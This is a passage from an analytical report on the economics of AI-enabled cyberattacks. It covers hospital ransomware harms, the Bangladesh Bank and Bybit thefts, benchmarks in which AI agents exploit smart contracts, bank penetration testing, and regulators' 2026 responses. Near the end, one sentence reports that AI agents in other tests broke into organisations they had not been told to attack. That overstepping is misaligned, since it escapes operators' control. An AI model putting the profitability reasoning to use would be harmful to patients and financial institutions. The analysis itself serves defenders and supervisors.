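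Investigations of single attacks find far fewer deaths. After the Synnovis attack, King's College Hospital concluded that a long wait for a blood test was one of several factors in a patient's death, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*. BOOM's *UK Hospital Cyberattack Leads To Patient Death And Major Service Disruption* cites a count of 170 cases with some harm. In Ireland, the head of the HSE said there was no indication that anyone had died because of the attack on it, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. This is weak evidence that nobody died, because an investigation will count a death only if someone connects it with the attack, and a seriously ill patient who dies after a delay may not look unusual.

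*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects 316 harms from 59 studies and from Reddit posts. It identifies two groups at particular risk: people for whom a delay of minutes or hours matters, such as stroke patients, and people who depend on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly, such as cancer patients and diabetics. More than half of the harms come from Reddit and can't be checked against medical records. The collection is useful for deciding which services to protect first, but it can't show how often each harm occurs.

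Including deaths in dollar terms can make the estimate much larger. If 100 older patients are in a hospital when an attack begins, and one more of them dies than would have without it, the loss at an assumed $10 million per life is more than 12 times the $0.8 million in ransom and recovery costs that SaferAI assumes for an attack on a small firm. A developer who sets a safety threshold in dollars has to decide whether to count deaths.

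More attacks do not necessarily cause proportionally more deaths. Both the criminal in Anthropic's report and the affiliate of The Gentlemen stole data and left the victims' files usable. When intruders got into email accounts at Bordeaux University Hospital in November 2026, care continued normally, according to Antoniuk. But in New Mexico, the hospitals unplugged their own computers to contain the break-in, so even an intruder who only wants data can lead hospitals to turn ambulances away.

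## What do the estimates say about banks and payment systems?

Hacking benchmarks measure little beyond the ability to break in, and breaking in is only part of the cost of stealing from a bank. Unlike a criminal who extorts a hospital and waits for the victim to pay, a bank thief takes the money himself, but he then has to hold on to it while banks and police try to freeze it.

### Three targets with different costs

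| Target | What the attacker needs | What he gains | What hacking benchmarks cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | A customer's login, or a customer he can deceive | Small sums from many people | Almost nothing |
| One institution's internal systems | Access, control of several machines, and knowledge of how the bank approves payments | One large theft or ransom | Known flaws and movement between machines |
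| Payment and clearing networks | Access to a system that many banks share, and a way to delay its recovery | Usually disruption, not money | Very little |

Fraud against customers depends on persuading them. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make this fraud cheaper by producing tailored phishing messages, fake identities and convincing imitations of real people. Suppose a person paid $15 an hour takes ten minutes to write a tailored message, which costs $2.50, and one recipient in 1,000 loses $1,000. Each message brings in $1 on average, so the fraud loses money if a person writes the messages and makes money if AI writes them for a few cents each. Neither CTFs nor cyber ranges test whether the recipient would believe the message or whether the bank would stop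 the payment.

A thief has little reason to bring down a payment network, because he needs it to move the money. A state that wants disruption might try to, and its costs would resemble those of attacking a power grid. It would have to understand an unusual system and keep the staff from restoring it. AISI's ranges simulate companies and an industrial plant, not a clearing house, so they provide little evidence about those costs.

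The damage could be large because some wholesale payment services, which handle large transfers between institutions, may have no substitute. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports this finding from a British exercise. Adrian and colleagues cite technical failures in the euro area's settlement services in February 2025 and in Britain's in 2023 as evidence that such outages can spread to core markets.

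### Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

In two thefts, much of the attackers' work came after the break-in. In February 2016, attackers used Bangladesh Bank's access to the SWIFT messaging network to order transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In February 2025, attackers took cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after breaking into a developer's computer at the company that supplied its wallet software. American authorities attributed both thefts to North Korea.

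| | Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Bybit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known preparation | About a year | 17 days from the developer's computer to the theft |
| Sum sought | About $951 million | About $1.5 billion |
| Sum that left the victim's account | $101 million | About $1.5 billion |
| Later stopped or recovered | About $35 million | About 4% frozen by April 2025 |
| Sum kept | About $66 million | Up to about $1.44 billion |

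The Bangladesh Bank thieves kept about 7% of what they tried to steal. The New York Fed carried out only five of their 35 orders and held the rest, partly because the receiving branch's address happened to contain a word on a sanctions list. One of the five orders, for $20 million, failed after a bank noticed that the thieves had misspelled "foundation". The other four, totaling $81 million, reached accounts in the Philippines. Much of that money disappeared through casinos, although a casino operator later returned about $15 million.

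If ten people had worked on the theft for a year at $100 an hour, their labour would have cost $2 million, or 3% of what they kept. An AI agent that did all of that work for free would have added less to their profit than one more successful transfer. A language model that corrected their spelling might have been worth up to $20 million, but hacking benchmarks would not have measured that improvement.

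If *V* is the sum sought, *k* the share that the thief keeps, *f* the launderers' fee and *C* the cost of everything else, his profit is

*k* × (1 − *f*) × *V* − *C*.

If we apply the 15% fee assumed earlier for ransoms, raising *k* from 7% to 8% in the Bangladesh case would have been worth about $8 million to the attackers, while halving the labour would have saved them $1 million.

The Bybit thieves got everything they went for, but then had difficulty laundering it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in April 2025 that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money and had lost track of about 28%. The thieves may struggle to spend money that investigators can trace, so $1.44 billion is the most they could have kept. A 15% laundering fee on that sum would be $216 million. Even if 100 people had spent a year preparing the theft, their labour would have cost less than a tenth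 of that. A state with its own launderers may pay a lower fee, but it would also have to pay its launderers.

### Agents that steal from blockchain contracts

Smart contracts (cryptocurrency programs) are the one area where a benchmark measures stolen money directly. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which they built in a project with Anthropic. It contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a particular moment, and has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that makes money from it.

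Ten models, with eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some models' training data may have included accounts of the original thefts. On 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, the best three models together succeeded on 19 and took up to $4.6 million.

A few large thefts account for most of these totals. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from contracts exploited after June 2025, $3.5 million of it through a single flaw. GPT-5 found the same flaw but took only $1.12 million, because it did not look for other places where the flaw would work. The two agents would have the same success rate on that task, so measuring in dollars shows a difference between them that the success rate would hide. But the dollar figure also depends heavily on how much money each contract happened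 to hold. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between how complex an exploit was and how much it earned.

The $4.6 million is income before subtracting the cost of searching for vulnerable contracts, so Xiao and colleagues also ran two agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

| GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts | |
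|---|---|
| Computing cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Total computing cost | $3,476 |
| Simulated takings | $3,694 |
| Net return | $218 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Net return per exploit | $109 |

At $100 an hour, a little over two hours of human work would have used up the profit. Two finds are also too few to establish a cost per success. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about $480 to $14,000, so searching this way could be quite profitable or lose a lot of money.

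Timing could matter more than computing cost. The more valuable flaw was worth about $2,500 in October 2025, but an attacker would have made almost $19,000 from it in June, when there was more money to take. That would have paid for the whole search five times. Competition matters too. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. If ten criminals had run the same search, together they would have spent almost $35,000 on computing to compete for $3,694.

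Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall, and report that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit dropped by 70.2% over four generations of Claude. But they spent most of their search money on contracts where the agent found nothing, and shorter successful runs would hardly reduce that cost. Quickly ruling out contracts that have no exploitable flaws would save far more.

Later results differ. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested five agents on 22 real incidents, with six hours for each. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent had scored 61.1% on an earlier benchmark's curated tasks. Three months later, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 43.7% on real incidents. Its top agent, which ran GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulated money from a set of 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

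Newer models may explain part of that difference, but the set-up probably matters too. The agents in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* often failed because they did not understand the other contracts their target relied on, or could not arrange the loans and transfers that a profitable attack needed. SCONE-bench gave its agents details of the exchanges where the target's tokens traded, a tool for finding the best route between currencies, and a starting balance of a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which for Ether is $3 billion at an assumed $3,000 per unit. A real attacker can sometimes borrow large sums for the length of one transaction, but has to work out how to arrange the loan.

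Huang and colleagues' figures make attacks look more profitable than they may be, because the contracts they tested were known to be vulnerable. The 200 cases cost $478 in total, at $2.39 each, or about $5.50 per success if the same agent achieved the 43.7% success rate. If an attacker had to examine 1,425 contracts to find one he could exploit, as GPT-5 did on average, each success would cost about $3,400 at the same $2.39 per contract.

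### Why a bank is different from a contract

Blockchain contracts are almost ideal targets for an AI agent. Anyone can read the code, so the agent can test attacks repeatedly on an exact copy without alerting the owner. It needs no login, and if the attack works, the money moves immediately and usually no bank can reverse the transfer.

A bank keeps its code and its procedures private. An intruder has to get in, learn who may approve a payment, avoid the staff who monitor the network, and send the money to accounts that will accept it. Most of the theft at Bangladesh Bank failed after the intruders had done everything a cyber range would test. SCONE-bench also excludes thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing the keys that control an account, so it would probably exclude the break-in at Bybit's supplier, although that theft was worth more than 300 times the $4.6 million.

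Xiao and colleagues argue that the same skills apply to ordinary software, and call their result a lower bound on the economic impact of agents' wider hacking abilities. The first claim is reasonable because finding a faulty calculation in a contract takes much the same reasoning as finding one in a bank's software. But the dollar figure doesn't apply to banks, because finding a flaw in a bank's code has no market value until someone uses the flaw to make a payment that the bank fails to stop.

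### Tests against live banks

Financial supervisors already run exercises that could show how far benchmark results carry over to real systems. In threat-led penetration testing, analysts first study which attackers are likely to target a bank and how they work. Professional testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's real systems, without most of its staff knowing about the test. Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024) describes CBEST, the Bank of England's version, as testing in "live" corporate environments. The EU's common framework is called TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to take such a test at least every three years, with an active phase of at least 12 weeks.

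Three testers working full time for 12 weeks would put in 1,440 hours, which would cost $144,000 at $100 an hour. If supervisors published how testers divided those hours between getting in, moving through the network and avoiding detection, an analyst could see how much of the cost an agent might replace. Records of the help testers receive would be just as useful. When testers get stuck, the few people at the bank who know about the test can give them a login or other help so the exercise can continue. A real attacker would have had to spend more or give up at each of those points.

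The tests could also narrow the estimate of *v*, the chance that an attacker reaches his goal before a defender stops him. If testers reached their goal unnoticed in 10 of 20 exercises, the 95% confidence interval for *v* would run from about 30% to 70%. In the earlier middle case, where access, computing and wasted effort cost $1,920 per attempt, the cost per success would then be between about $2,700 and $6,400. Access to a bank would probably cost much more than that case assumes, but the range would at least be based on tests against real defences.

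Little of this information is public. British regulators used to share CBEST results only with participating firms but now publish an annual summary, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings*. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* drew on the penetration tests and on assessments of how well firms detected and responded to them. The summaries describe shared weaknesses but omit what each bank's test cost and how far the testers got. Under DORA, firms send their findings and repair plans to the authorities, who do not publish them.

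American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlights slow installation of fixes and weak control over who can log in. Benchmarks that use published flaws are relevant to slow installation of fixes. Weak login controls may let an attacker in without an exploit, so the benchmarks are less useful for estimating the cost of that kind of attack.

Supervisors could release figures on attack stages and detection without naming banks, though with few tests a year they would have to group the results carefully so that banks can't be identified. A list of the stages that testers failed to complete would help attackers less than a list of flaws. The figures would still leave out laundering, because testers don't keep the money, and they would cover only human testers. AI agents could attempt the same objectives afterwards, but banks would have good reason to hesitate,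 since agents in other tests this year broke into organisations they hadn't been told to attack.

### How financial authorities responded in 2026

Supervisors reacted within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview's announcement in April. *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an email that Canada's regulator sent to banks' technology chiefs that month. In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that current models might already exceed skilled practitioners in some areas, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that American regulators had set no formal expectations by the end of May.

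The European Central Bank (ECB) went furthest. On 7 July it gave euro area banks until 31 October to submit plans for countering AI-enabled attacks, and postponed a separate survey to free up their staff. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* contrasts this with the Bank of England, whose governor, Andrew Bailey, said that it was "not about issuing edicts". Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve official, argued the same day for lighter supervision of lower-risk uses of AI. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally and had warned the G20 about the newest models by September (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

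The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) gives as a reason that financial stability has relied partly on advanced, coordinated attacks being expensive and on successful attacks rarely happening at the same time. If attacks become cheap, several banks may have to recover at once, especially if they all use the same faulty software.

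The ESRB also expects banks to lose much of the time they now have to install fixes, because an agent can study a newly released fix and work out the flaw it repairs. Banks have to test changes before installing them, so they can't move as fast as attackers. This argument is convincing for known flaws. The ESRB's wider claim, that attackers will be able to target particular institutions on "a relatively low budget", is less well supported. The ESRB cites AISI's results on The Last Ones, where the agent starts inside the network and nobody tries to stop it, and gives no figure for the budget.

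The only cost estimate from these responses seems to be in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) assume that a full attack uses 100 million tokens. They estimate that the computing would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek. The bulletin presents their own views, not the BIS's official view.

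These are costs per attempt. At the 30% success rate that Mythos Preview first achieved on The Last Ones, each success would cost about $17,000 to $33,000, compared with $2,000 for AISI's estimated 20 hours of expert work. The figure of $50 to $100 is even easier to misread, because only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed a full attack in the bulletin's results.

The estimates for expensive models are probably too high. AISI reportedly paid about $85 for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, while Aldasoro and colleagues' figures imply $1,000 to $2,000 with Opus 4.8. One possible reason is that an agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and providers charge far less for repeated text. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder Zero Energy range later cost $168. A supervisor who relied on the bulletin could therefore overestimate the computing cost of a capable attack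 tenfold or more, yet underestimate the total cost because the bulletin omits access, detection and laundering.

None of the authorities seems to have published an estimate of the losses that AI-enabled attacks would cause. The ESRB describes three scenarios, ranging from thefts at small banks and cryptocurrency firms to disruption of the whole system, but states that they imply no likelihood. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF explain how an attack could spread through shared suppliers but do not estimate the losses. The ESRB also cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which by some estimates cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. The update was an accident, so those losses suggest how much a failure at one widely used supplier can cost, but not how much an attacker would have to spend to cause one.
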